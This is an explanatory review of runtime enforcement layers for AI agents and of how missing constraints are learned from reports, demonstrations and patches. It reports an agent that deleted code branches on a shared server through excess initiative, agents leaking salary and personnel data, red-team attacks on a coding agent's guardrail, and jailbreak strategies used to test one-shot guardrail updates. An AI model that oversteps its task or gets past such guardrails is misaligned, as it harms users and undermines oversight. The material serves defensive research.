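# Learning new constraints at runtime from flagged violations and feedback

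## Enforcement layers and how a missing constraint comes to light

An enforcement layer is a component outside the decision-making part of an AI system that checks each action the system proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it. Engineers put such layers around traffic-light controllers, drones, office assistants and programs that write and run code. A layer can enforce only the constraints it is given, and its designers almost always leave some out. An *omitted constraint* is a limit that the system should have stayed within but that nobody wrote into the layer. It usually comes to light after deployment, when a user complains, an auditor finds a gap, something breaks, or people are seen doing the same job differently from the system. Specialists in formal verification, machine learning and security have proposed quite different ways for the layer to acquire the missing constraint while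 the system keeps running.

### What the layer does at each step

The system under supervision (the *agent*, in most of the literature) reads its situation and proposes an action, such as turning a light green, sending an email or deleting a folder. The enforcement layer receives the proposal with some record of the context, compares it with the constraints and returns a verdict before the action is carried out. Designs differ in what follows a refusal. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which the layer can send back a correction, for instance that a required parameter is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. After a set number of failures, the layer blocks the action for good and alerts a person.

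The layer can go wrong in two directions. A *false allow* is an action that it let through and should have blocked. A *false block* is an action that it blocked and should have let through. Reducing one tends to increase the other, and figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company about its coding agent, give an idea of the exchange rate. The layer there works in two stages. A quick filter, with instructions to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter stopped. With both stages running, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but false allows rose to 17%. (The figures for dangerous actions rest on only 52 cases, though these came from real sessions.)

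Whether 17% is tolerable depends on what the layer replaces. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, while the layer blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Shields and guardrails

A *shield* is an enforcement layer that engineers compute from a formal specification, with a proof that the specification holds. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware controllers and illustrated it with the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be too complicated to verify, since it responds to sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day. The most important properties are few: the two roads never have green together, both have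 red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The shield monitors the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of these properties. It must also interfere as little as possible, because holding both lights at red would be safe but would stop traffic, and the controller does many useful things that the specification does not mention.

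Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. In both cases the shield is computed from a model of the environment, and the proof holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state explicitly that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

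A *guardrail* is an enforcement layer for systems built on language models. It consists of rules, a classifier or a second model, and usually isn't backed by a proof. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a typical one for agents that operate a computer. A second model receives the user's instruction, the screen state and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it outputs a short reason, which the agent uses to propose a different one.

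Such a model can weigh considerations that nobody managed to formalise, but Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *VEPA* that its decisions can be inconsistent and its reading of a policy ambiguous. They prefer guardrails made of executable rules, which always give the same verdict on the same input. A language model still has to translate free text into the fields that the rules refer to, and the guarantees don't cover any mistakes it makes in that translation.

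### Why the constraints are incomplete

Constraints are missing partly because of the effort of writing them. Bloem and colleagues remark that a complete specification can be as hard to write as the system itself, and a shield is attractive because it needs only a few critical properties. Leaving the specification incomplete is therefore a sensible choice, but the shield won't enforce any property left out of it.

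More effort would not close the gap, however, because much of what counts as acceptable is local. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiSA* that it depends on an organisation's own rules, users' shifting expectations and how much risk is tolerable in a given task, none of which a designer can list in advance. Privacy is the clearest example. The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, rather than on whether the information is inherently public or secret. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes each flow by its sender, subject, recipient, type of information and the terms on which the information passes. Three of its four scenario types call for withholding the information and one calls for sharing it, so an agent that always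 does the same thing will fail in some scenarios.

The same holds for program code, which a team can routinely send to its private repository but would leak by sending to a public one. Anthropic therefore leaves parts of its guardrail for customers to complete in ordinary prose. Customers describe which destinations they trust, where their sensitive data is, and which audiences may see it. Until a customer specifies the audiences, the guardrail uses a broad guess.

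Sometimes every rule is present, but the designers have not specified which takes priority when two conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, draw an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One item advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. A self-driving car that meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line can obey both only if the lane is unusually wide. Nobody notices the missing priority until both rules apply on the same stretch of road.

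### Four kinds of feedback

A *flagged violation* is an action that the layer should have blocked, according to a user, an auditor or an incident report. The flag marks that action as wrong in its particular circumstances, but doesn't show which of those circumstances made it wrong or how widely the objection applies. Flags can also be mistaken. Kim and colleagues note that users disagree with one another, misattribute failures and report preferences as safety concerns, and that in live use their reports may arrive late or in clusters. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. If an agent sends private data to the wrong person, the recipient may see no reason to complain and the person harmed may never find out.

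A false-block report flags the opposite error, an action that was blocked but should have been allowed, and it tends to arrive promptly because the block has stopped somebody's work. Claude Code keeps a list of recent refusals from which the user can allow a retry, and the user can make a more lasting change by adding an exception or naming a destination as trusted. Anthropic advises that repeated refusals for one destination usually mean that the guardrail lacks context. But the person who reports a false block also wanted the action to go ahead, so the report shows that the block was inconvenient, not necessarily that it was mistaken. If engineers adjusted a layer on such reports alone, it would gradually become more permissive.

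Incident and audit reports carry more information because they set out a sequence of events and often a cause. One entry in Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. The recorded cause was excess initiative, which is far more useful to a rule-writer than knowing only that the branches were deleted. Audits also find holes that have not yet hurt anyone, but they reveal little about frequency. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's guardrail with artificial cases, Anthropic cautioned that the resulting miss rate did not describe ordinary traffic.

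A *demonstration* is a recorded course of action by someone who is presumed to respect the constraints. Demonstrations accumulate without anyone having to complain, and they provide many examples of acceptable behavior but no explicit prohibitions. If the payroll clerk has never emailed a salary file to the sales team, she may be observing a limit, or the sales team may never have asked. Telling which requires knowing what she was trying to achieve and whether the avoided action would have helped. *Inverse constraint learning* is the inference of unknown constraints from demonstrations, given the demonstrator's goal. Unlike the other methods, it needs demonstrations. In the setting that Kim and colleagues study, the learner receives only the cases that the guardrail misjudged, with the corrected verdict, and no successful runs.

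### From report to patch

Feedback from any source enters a six-step loop: reporting the problem, diagnosing it, drafting a candidate rule, checking the rule, deploying it, and watching for the problem to recur. The report has to preserve the context as well as the action, because the later steps need both.

Diagnosis means working out whether the layer erred because a constraint was missing, an existing constraint was too narrow, or the layer lacked a fact. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic repaired its guardrail mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, since another prohibition would have been the wrong fix.

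The next step is to write a candidate rule. Any change to the layer in response to feedback is a *patch*, and this step determines how broad the patch is, sometimes by accident. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system in which the agent halts after an incident, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In their example, a sensitive file ends up in an unprotected directory, and the resulting rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule doesn't mention whether the files are sensitive, so read literally, it blocks harmless copying and misses sensitive files copied from anywhere else.

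To catch such slips, the check looks for *regressions*, decisions that were right before the patch and wrong after it, and tries the patch on *held-out variants*, cases related to the reported one that were not used to make the patch. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives its rules from documented failures of coding agents on 282 tasks and, as is usual, reserves another 100 tasks for testing. Apollo likewise held back a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the repaired guardrail caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

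A patch that passes goes into service, either immediately or after a period of probation. Someone then monitors whether the failure returns and whether false blocks increase. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, this cycle runs once a day. In a real office, weeks may pass before the next report starts another cycle.

### One report and four possible rules

Suppose a company's office agent can read staff files and send email, and its enforcement layer has a single rule, which forbids sending files marked confidential outside the company. (Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their method with almost the same rule.) A user flags that the agent has sent one employee's salary file to a colleague in another department. The file wasn't marked confidential and the colleague works for the company, so the action met neither condition of the rule, and the layer allowed it, as designed.

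The case is realistic. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave simulated office tasks to nine models from 2024 and 2025 and counted how often a message disclosed at least one item that it should have withheld. The averages ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages within the company. GPT-5's rate, for example, was 16.7% with external recipients and 41.7% between peers.

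Four rules fit the salary report equally well. The company could block that file, block salary files to anyone outside payroll, block all personnel data, or block all internal attachments, meaning every attachment to a colleague. Each would have stopped the reported action. They part company on its neighbours:

| Proposed action | Right decision | Block that file | Block salary files outside payroll | Block all personnel data | Block all internal attachments |
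|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the file, to the same colleague | Block | False allow | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Another employee's salary file, to a colleague outside payroll | Block | False allow | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An employee's medical certificate, to a teammate | Block | False allow | False allow | Correct | Correct |
| Another unmarked salary file, to an outside recruiter | Block | False allow | Correct | Correct | False allow |
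| The reported file, to the payroll clerk who processes it | Allow | False block | Correct | False block | False block |
| Another employee's salary file, to that employee | Allow | Correct | False block | False block | False block |
| A project schedule, to a colleague | Allow | Correct | Correct | Correct | False block |

The narrowest rule gives almost no protection and still obstructs payroll. The broadest is a *scope restriction*, a coarse patch that removes the system from a whole class of situations. It blocks schedules and minutes as well as salaries, yet an unmarked salary file can still be sent outside the organisation, because the old rule applies only to marked files and the new one only to files sent to colleagues. The scope restriction is attractive because it needs no judgement. To apply either of the two rules in between, the layer must recognise salary or personnel data from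 the content of an unmarked file, and it will sometimes fail.

A rule that handled all seven cases would be something like "personnel data may go only to the person it concerns and to staff whose task requires it." This rule depends on the data's subject, the recipient and the purpose, and nothing in the user's report favors it over the other four. A complaint from an employee who cannot obtain her own payslip would rule out three of the candidates, and a month of the payroll department's ordinary email might rule out as many without any complaint.

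### Five answers

Some researchers would first infer the missing limits from the ordinary email of people who already respect them. Others would write a patch from the first few reports and rely on later reports to correct it. Those who work with shields would add the new constraint to the formal specification and recompute the shield, so that the proof still holds. Adaptive guardrails such as LiSA and VEPA would let a language model draft the rule but enforce it only after checks and supporting evidence. The most cautious researchers would restrict the agent in advance to situations whose constraints are well understood, rather than wait for a mistake such as a misdirected salary file.

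The enforcement layers differ in three ways. The first is speed, measured by how many harmful actions get through before the gap closes. The second is reach, or whether a patch made in response to one report also covers the cases of the medical certificate and the outside recruiter. The third is how they handle accumulated patches, since a layer with several hundred may contain rules that contradict one another, block legitimate work or undo earlier repairs.

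## Learning constraints from people who already respect them

In the salary example, the payroll clerk already follows the rule that the enforcement layer lacks. She sends payslips only to the employees they belong to and salary files only to the colleagues who process them. Her outbox already held hundreds of correct decisions about personnel data before the agent made its mistake. Researchers in inverse constraint learning would start from that outbox. If careful people already obey the missing constraint, a learner can infer it from what they avoid, before any leak occurs.

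The approach also suits rules that people follow without being able to state them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who choose their speed and their distance from the car ahead according to traffic, weather and social norms. Few drivers could write those limits down, but recordings of highway traffic contain many examples of drivers keeping to them.

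The difficulty is to tell avoidance from indifference, which is why the learner also needs to know the person's goal.

### Cheaper paths that nobody takes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) make the simplest version of this argument in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Suppose a person steers a robot to a target and wants the shortest path. The learner already knows her goal and the robot's mechanics, so if the robot could physically have followed a shorter path, that path must break a constraint the learner doesn't know. Her own path breaks no constraint, so each demonstration supplies one safe path and any number of unsafe ones, without anyone having to drive the robot along them.

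The learner divides the space into cells, each either safe or forbidden. It then samples paths that score better on the task's objective than the demonstrated one, have the same start and end, and respect the robot's known limits. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, and every sampled path must contain at least one forbidden cell. An integer program (here, a search over yes-or-no values) finds cell labels that satisfy all these conditions. A long unsafe path is weak evidence, because any cell on it could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstrated path fixed and vary a short stretch. If the sampled path enters only one cell that the demonstrated path does not, that cell must be forbidden.

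They illustrate the gain on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Initially, there are 2^25 possible forbidden regions, about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations, used only as evidence of which cells are safe, reduce these to 256. Adding the lower-cost paths as evidence leaves three. These three differ in two cells, and no further demonstration could show which region is correct, because no task has a lower-cost path that runs through just one of those cells.

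This limit is general. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most a certain distance per step, demonstrations can establish with certainty that a point is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the forbidden region's edge. This is less serious for a robot, which has to cross the edge to reach the interior, than for an office agent, which can attach a medical certificate to an email without first committing a milder violation.

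### Ranking the constraints that fit

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, the learner needs some way to choose between them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraints that make the observed behavior most probable. They also drop the assumption that people always find the best path. In their model, a person picks among the permitted paths at random, with a strong preference for the better ones:

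P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted paths, and a forbidden path has probability zero. Forbidding a path removes its term from Z, which raises the probability of every remaining path. The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids the paths with the most total probability without forbidding anything a demonstrator did.

Suppose a demonstrator has two routes to her goal, a short one with a reward of −2 and a long one with a reward of −4, and chooses each open route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135 and exp(−4) is about 0.018, she takes the long route about 12% of the time if both are open. If the short route is forbidden, she takes the long one every time. A single long-route demonstration therefore favors the hypothesis that the short route is forbidden by about 8 to 1. Two demonstrations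 favor it by about 70 to 1, and three by about 590 to 1.

Forbidding a cell that lies on neither route eliminates no path, so Z and the probability of every demonstration stay the same. The evidence for that constraint therefore stays at 1 to 1, however many demonstrations there are.

Real problems have too many combinations of constraints to compare them all, so Scobee and Sastry build the set greedily. Each candidate constraint bans a place, an action or a feature of the situation. The algorithm discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, adds the remaining one that would remove the most probability, and repeats. The resulting set always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best possible set of the same size would remove. The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behavior.

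Without the stopping rule, the best-scoring answer would be to forbid everything that no demonstrator happened to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the same safeguard as an explicit penalty on the number of constraints. On a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells, with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the constraints that shaped the demonstrated routes but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban, because the goal lay to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the learned constraints matched the data closely, but many of them were spurious.

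In the office, the useful bans are those on features. Payroll's ordinary email already rules out three of the four candidate rules for the salary report. The fourth, a ban on sending the one reported file, is ruled out once somebody sends that file to the clerk who processes it. The learner then has no rule left, unless its designers have given it features for whom the data concerns and what the recipient's task is.

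### Replacing the list with a neural network

A list of candidates works for a grid. A walking robot has dozens of continuous measurements, and nobody can list every combination. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that gives any action in any situation a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a path is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to condemn it. Training alternates between an agent and the network:

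1. Train an agent to earn as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids.
2. Record a batch of paths from this agent.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of steps in the human demonstrations and lower the scores of steps in the agent's paths.
4. Pull all scores gently towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.
5. Return to the agent, and repeat until it behaves like the demonstrators.

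At first the network forbids almost nothing, and the agent takes the short route. The demonstrators avoid that route, so its scores fall and the agent looks for another shortcut. Where the agent and the demonstrators take the same steps, the upward and downward adjustments to their scores roughly cancel. Retraining the agent is the slow part, so Anwar and colleagues reuse each batch of paths for several adjustments, reweighting the paths as the network changes, and collect a new batch once the old one is unrepresentative.

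In their tests, two simulated robots had to learn that part of the terrain was off limits. The method did as well as the expert demonstrators, but so did an adapted version of a well-known imitation method. The researchers then transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, a simple point-like one with a different task and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Here, only agents that used the new method's constraint did as well as an expert. Constraints from the imitation method and from a plain classifier also prevented all violations, but they forbade so much that the robots got less reward than robots with no constraint. This is a reason for an enforcement layer to learn the constraint separately from the behavior, since the agent it constrains will change.

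### Running it after a violation

Demonstrations can also come after deployment. Suppose a user flags the misdirected salary file. The clerk then handles the same request herself and sends the same colleague a sheet of departmental totals instead. Her email shows that the recipient is allowed, and so are internal attachments in general. That leaves what the agent's email had and hers lacked, which is one person's salary. The learner proposes constraints on that difference, drops any that earlier demonstrations violate, and passes the best one to the enforcement layer.

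In Chou and colleagues' terms, the agent has already found the cheaper path, and the corrective demonstration shows what a careful person does from the same starting point. One such pair can be worth many unrelated demonstrations, because it holds everything else constant. (How many corrections a learner needs in general is a question for the theory of learning from reports.)

The nearest experiment is one by Scobee and Sastry with 16 volunteers. The researchers first recorded people walking across an empty floor and inferred how they traded off distance. They then added an obstacle, recorded more walks, and used an algorithm to look for constraints that would explain the change. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere. The first recordings gave the researchers a baseline they understood, and the inferred constraints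 described what had changed since. A company could use its own records in the same way after a reorganisation or a new privacy rule, provided that its staff had adapted to the change and the agent hadn't.

A person watching the agent can also stop it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats emergency stops as supplementary feedback, which cannot teach an agent its goals on its own. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when the goal is a weighted sum of features, stops leave strictly more ambiguity about it than comparisons between freely chosen paths do. This is because a stop shows only that halting was better than continuing on that particular path.

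Both results concern goals. For a missing constraint, stops have an advantage over demonstrations because they occur wherever the agent goes. A careful person has no reason to visit the forbidden cell that lies on neither route, so no demonstration will reveal that it is forbidden. If the agent heads towards it, an observer can stop the agent there. A prompt stop also narrows the problem to the next step or two, whereas a complaint a week later could be about any part of the path. But somebody has to be watching, and a nervous observer will also stop the agent when it is doing no harm. The most informative response is probably to stop the agent and then finish the task by hand, which provides a corrective demonstration from the point where the agent went wrong.

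### How well it has worked

Liu and colleagues built the first common benchmark for these methods in 2022. It had five simulated robots with limits on where they could go and two highway-driving tasks built from recordings of real traffic, which the researchers cut into 3,041 scenarios. Nobody knows the true constraints of human drivers, so the researchers imposed known ones and trained artificial experts to obey them. They then gave each learner the experts' demonstrations without the constraints and counted how often the resulting agent broke them. The table compares Anwar and colleagues' neural method with Liu and colleagues' Bayesian variant, which keeps a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate.

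| Task | Hidden limit | Runs with a violation, neural method | Runs with a violation, Bayesian variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | Position at least −3 | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | Position at least −3 | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | Position at least −0.015 | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | Position at least −3 | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | Position at most 0.5 | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | At most 40 metres per second | 31% | 24% |
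| Highway, distance | At least 20 metres | 41% | 31% |

These were poor results for anything that has to enforce a limit. An adversarial imitation method had fewer violations on the highway (14% and 19%), but its agents drove so badly that they collected far less reward. The limits tested were also very simple. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, note that researchers had tested the neural methods mainly on straight-line limits in one dimension, and found that these methods did relatively poorly on curved ones. They attribute part of the problem to the cancelling adjustments, which conflict where the agent's paths overlap with the demonstrations. The network can then mark places that demonstrators visited safely as forbidden.

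As a remedy, they treat everything in the demonstrations as allowed and everything on the agent's suspiciously good paths as undecided. They label an undecided step as forbidden only if it is far from anything a demonstrator did. Someone still has to choose the distance threshold, and if it is zero, nearly everything that nobody demonstrated becomes forbidden.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Many earlier methods let a half-trained agent discover the limits by breaking them, or learned from recordings of agents that had. The new method first uses the demonstrations to model how the system responds to actions. Within that model, it makes small random changes to the expert's actions and keeps the variations that would have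 earned more reward than the expert did. If the expert was doing as well as the rules allowed, these variations must break a rule, so the learner treats them as examples of violations. It also uses the mathematical conditions that hold when someone is doing as well as possible right at a limit.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for the strongest earlier method that also avoids live exploration. On five robot tasks, it reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with that earlier method, which had received 200,000 extra recorded steps from agents that might have broken the rules. On one four-legged robot, the average fell from about 82 violating steps in 1,000 to about 15. This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of the proof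 of safety that a shield provides. On three of the five tasks, the safer agents earned less reward.

### Access rules from recorded agent runs

All these experiments involve robots, cars or people crossing a floor, where the goal is roughly to arrive quickly. *AgentGuardian* (2026) applies learning from recorded behavior to language-model agents, using the agent's own behavior as the demonstrations. Before the agent goes live, users give it only valid inputs during a staging phase. Monitoring software records which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. A policy generator turns the recordings into a context-aware access policy for each tool, and an enforcement component checks the agent's calls against these policies in real time.

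This is much easier to apply in an office than a method that needs a reward for every email. But without a goal, the recordings can't show whether the agent avoided something or just never needed it. AgentGuardian relies on the staging phase to define the full range of legitimate behavior. That brings it close to the degenerate answer Scobee and Sastry warn about, which forbids everything unobserved. This answer is less absurd for an enforcement layer than for a robot, since a list of permitted actions is a respectable security policy, but it can block legitimate actions. An agent staged in June may never have produced year-end tax statements, so a strict policy would stop it from producing them in January.

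The opposite error, permitting something that should be forbidden, is harder to notice. If the agent sent somebody a salary file during staging and nobody objected, the recording counts as legitimate behavior, and the policy may permit the same thing later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, places deriving policies at the start of an agent's workflow because the later controls enforce the restrictions defined there. A mistake at this stage therefore affects all of those controls.

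### Where the assumptions give way

A learner needs to know what a demonstrator wanted before it can infer that something she didn't do is forbidden. If the demonstrator in the two-route example likes the scenery on the long route, so that its true reward exceeds that of the short one by 2, she would take it 88% of the time with no constraint at all. Three long-route trips would then favor "short route forbidden" by only about 1.5 to 1, but a learner with the wrong reward would still calculate odds of 590 to 1. More demonstrations make the error worse, because the false odds multiply with each trip. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behavior, and most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the goal is known.

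For robots, the assumption that the goal is known is often reasonable, and Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment shows how to weaken it by first learning the goal from behavior in a setting without the constraint. The assumption is much harder to defend for office work. A clerk who never emails the sales team may be following a rule or may dislike the team. Chou and colleagues would expect a constraint, unlike a preference, to hold across tasks with different goals. If payroll, recruitment and legal staff have different goals but all withhold the same kind of file from the same kind of recipient, a shared rule becomes the better explanation.

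The demonstrator must also be competent. Someone who doesn't know about the short route will always take the long one, and the learner will conclude that the short one is forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow a margin for this. In their driving-simulator test, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the human's path, and the probability that it was unsafe fell to zero as the costs became equal. Peng and Billard use a similar margin. But margins reduce what the learner can infer. If demonstrators may take routes that cost up to twice as much as necessary, a demonstrated route with a cost of 4 is no evidence that a route with a cost of 2 is forbidden.

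The demonstrators must also obey the rule. Scobee and Sastry's method discards any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so one short-route trip among a thousand reduces the probability of "short route forbidden" to zero. Office records surely contain similar violations, such as a few misdirected salary files. When Liu and colleagues put violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, the learned agents broke the rules more often as the share rose. The neural method of Anwar and colleagues did best, probably because its scores can tolerate some contradictory demonstrations, but it also deteriorated badly at 80%. Screening the records first would help, but someone would have to recognise violations of a rule that nobody has written yet.

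The hardest problem is that demonstrations reveal a constraint only where it stops people from doing what they would otherwise have done. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) gives an exact requirement for linear constraints. To recover one perfectly, the learner needs at least as many independent moments when the demonstrator is at the limit as there are variables in the system's state, and it must know which moments those are. If people keep well clear of a limit, or have no reason to approach it, the demonstrations don't determine where it lies.

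Bayesian methods partly address this problem. Liu and colleagues' variant gives each action in each situation a distribution of scores, and its agent must satisfy every constraint drawn from that distribution, which makes it cautious where data is thin. An enforcement layer could use the same information to allow what is clearly acceptable, block what is clearly forbidden and refer the rest to a person. Other researchers have used such confidence estimates to reduce the risk of violations, although Zhang and colleagues object that these methods still need to try actions in the environment. A distribution also doesn't add evidence, so if the learner gave the cell that lies on neither route a 10% chance of being forbidden before any demonstrations, it will still give it 10% afterwards. That figure at least reflects the lack of evidence, and an enforcement layer is safer if it tracks which of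 its constraints are guesses.

A better approach is to choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a learner that keeps a statistical model of where the boundary might be and finds the point on it where the estimate is least certain. It then requests a demonstration between a start and a goal chosen so that the best permitted path should touch the boundary at that point. With a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learner classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points correctly, against 94.23% when it picked starts and goals at random, which is about a seventh as many errors. The demonstrator in this simulation was an optimisation program rather than a person, who might make mistakes. The method also recovered the obstacle more accurately than random choice did on a real robot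 arm.

This method would work for the cell on neither route, since the learner could ask for a trip whose best route runs through it. In the office, the learner could give the clerk an invented request from a recruiter and see what she sends. However, the learner can only ask about distinctions it already represents. If it has no feature for whom a file concerns, it won't vary that in its requests, and the missing constraint will come to light as it did before, when somebody complains.

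## Patching quickly from a few reports

Some researchers assume that every enforcement layer has gaps, and judge a layer by how well it recovers after someone reports one. They would treat the misdirected salary file as a normal event and focus on how the company responds to it.

This approach comes from software security, where companies ship products with unknown flaws and fix those flaws as they are discovered. In *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), Perkins, Kim and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for maintainers to develop and distribute a security fix. Their system, ClearView, does this in minutes, without access to the source code or human involvement.

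### Repairing a browser while it runs

Like inverse constraint learning, ClearView starts from a record of good behavior. It watches a program run normally and collects *invariants*, properties that held every time the program reached a given instruction. One might be that a string's length is at least one, another that an instruction only ever calls one of three functions. Many invariants are accidents of the runs that ClearView happened to observe, so it enforces none of them until something fails:

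1. A monitor detects a failure, such as a write outside the permitted memory, stops the program and records where it happened.
2. ClearView adds checks on the invariants near that place.
3. The failure occurs twice more, and ClearView looks for invariants that these runs broke and normal runs never did.
4. It writes patches that force those invariants to hold, for instance by changing a negative length to one or skipping a function call.
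5. It tries the patches in the running program and discards any that leave the failure in place or cause a crash.

In February 2008, eleven engineers from the security company Sparta attacked ClearView on behalf of DARPA, the US military's research agency. They had its full source code and prepared ten exploits against an early version of the Firefox browser. ClearView's monitors blocked all ten. For seven, ClearView also found a patch that let Firefox keep working under attack. After the exercise, it patched two more, one with a wider search for invariants and the other with more examples of normal use. The tenth needed an invariant about a sum of lengths, which ClearView could not express.

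Producing a working patch took 4.9 minutes on average and required at least four attacks. For three of the flaws, the attackers alternated between several versions of their exploit, and the patch still arrived just as soon and stopped every version. The patched browser displayed 57 ordinary web pages exactly as before.

ClearView worked under favorable conditions, because it had learned its invariants from twelve web pages chosen to exercise the parts of Firefox with known weaknesses. Qi, Long and colleagues, whose team shares a member with ClearView's, later judged in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) that ClearView had removed nine of the ten vulnerabilities and that at least four of its patches were correct. Other repair systems did much worse. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi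 and colleagues found correct ones for only two. Nearly all the GenProg patches that passed the tests just deleted functionality, which in a program amounts to a scope restriction.

The method also applies to office email. The mail log might yield three invariants: attachments are smaller than 10 megabytes, salary files go only to payroll or the employee concerned, and this colleague never receives attachments. The reported email broke the last two. A second report with a different recipient would leave only the rule about salary files.

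But ClearView's monitor stopped every attack while the system was still learning, so the extra attacks caused nothing worse than a restart. No such monitor exists for salary files sent to the wrong person, so a second report means a second leak. It is therefore much more important for an office guardrail to learn what it can from the first report.

### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guardrail can learn from a single example of a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a language model produce harmful content that it has been trained to refuse. Attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears.

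The study used six known strategies, ranging from disguising a harmful request to leading up to it over several turns of conversation. Each strategy had an original version and an altered one, and the guardrail, a small classifier, was given examples only of the original. The harmful requests in the test prompts also differed from those in the examples. The guardrail screened prompts sent to three models of the time, including GPT-4o.

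Because one example is very little to train on, another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy. It summarised how the example worked, then applied the same approach to a different harmful request. This step largely determines which other cases the patch will cover. The imitations keep the attacker's method and vary the goal, so the guardrail learns to detect the method. For the salary report, the model would have to guess whether to vary the employee, the recipient or the kind of data.

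Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating the guardrail with this material:

| Update | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The classifier trains further on the attacks, the imitations and harmless prompts | Best on original and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in false blocks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns, and a match with any of them blocks the prompt | Strong on original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
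| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts prompts by a numerical summary of their content | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in context | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on original ones |

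With one example per strategy, fine-tuning reduced the attackers' success rate by 99.6% on the original attacks and by 93.6% on the altered ones.

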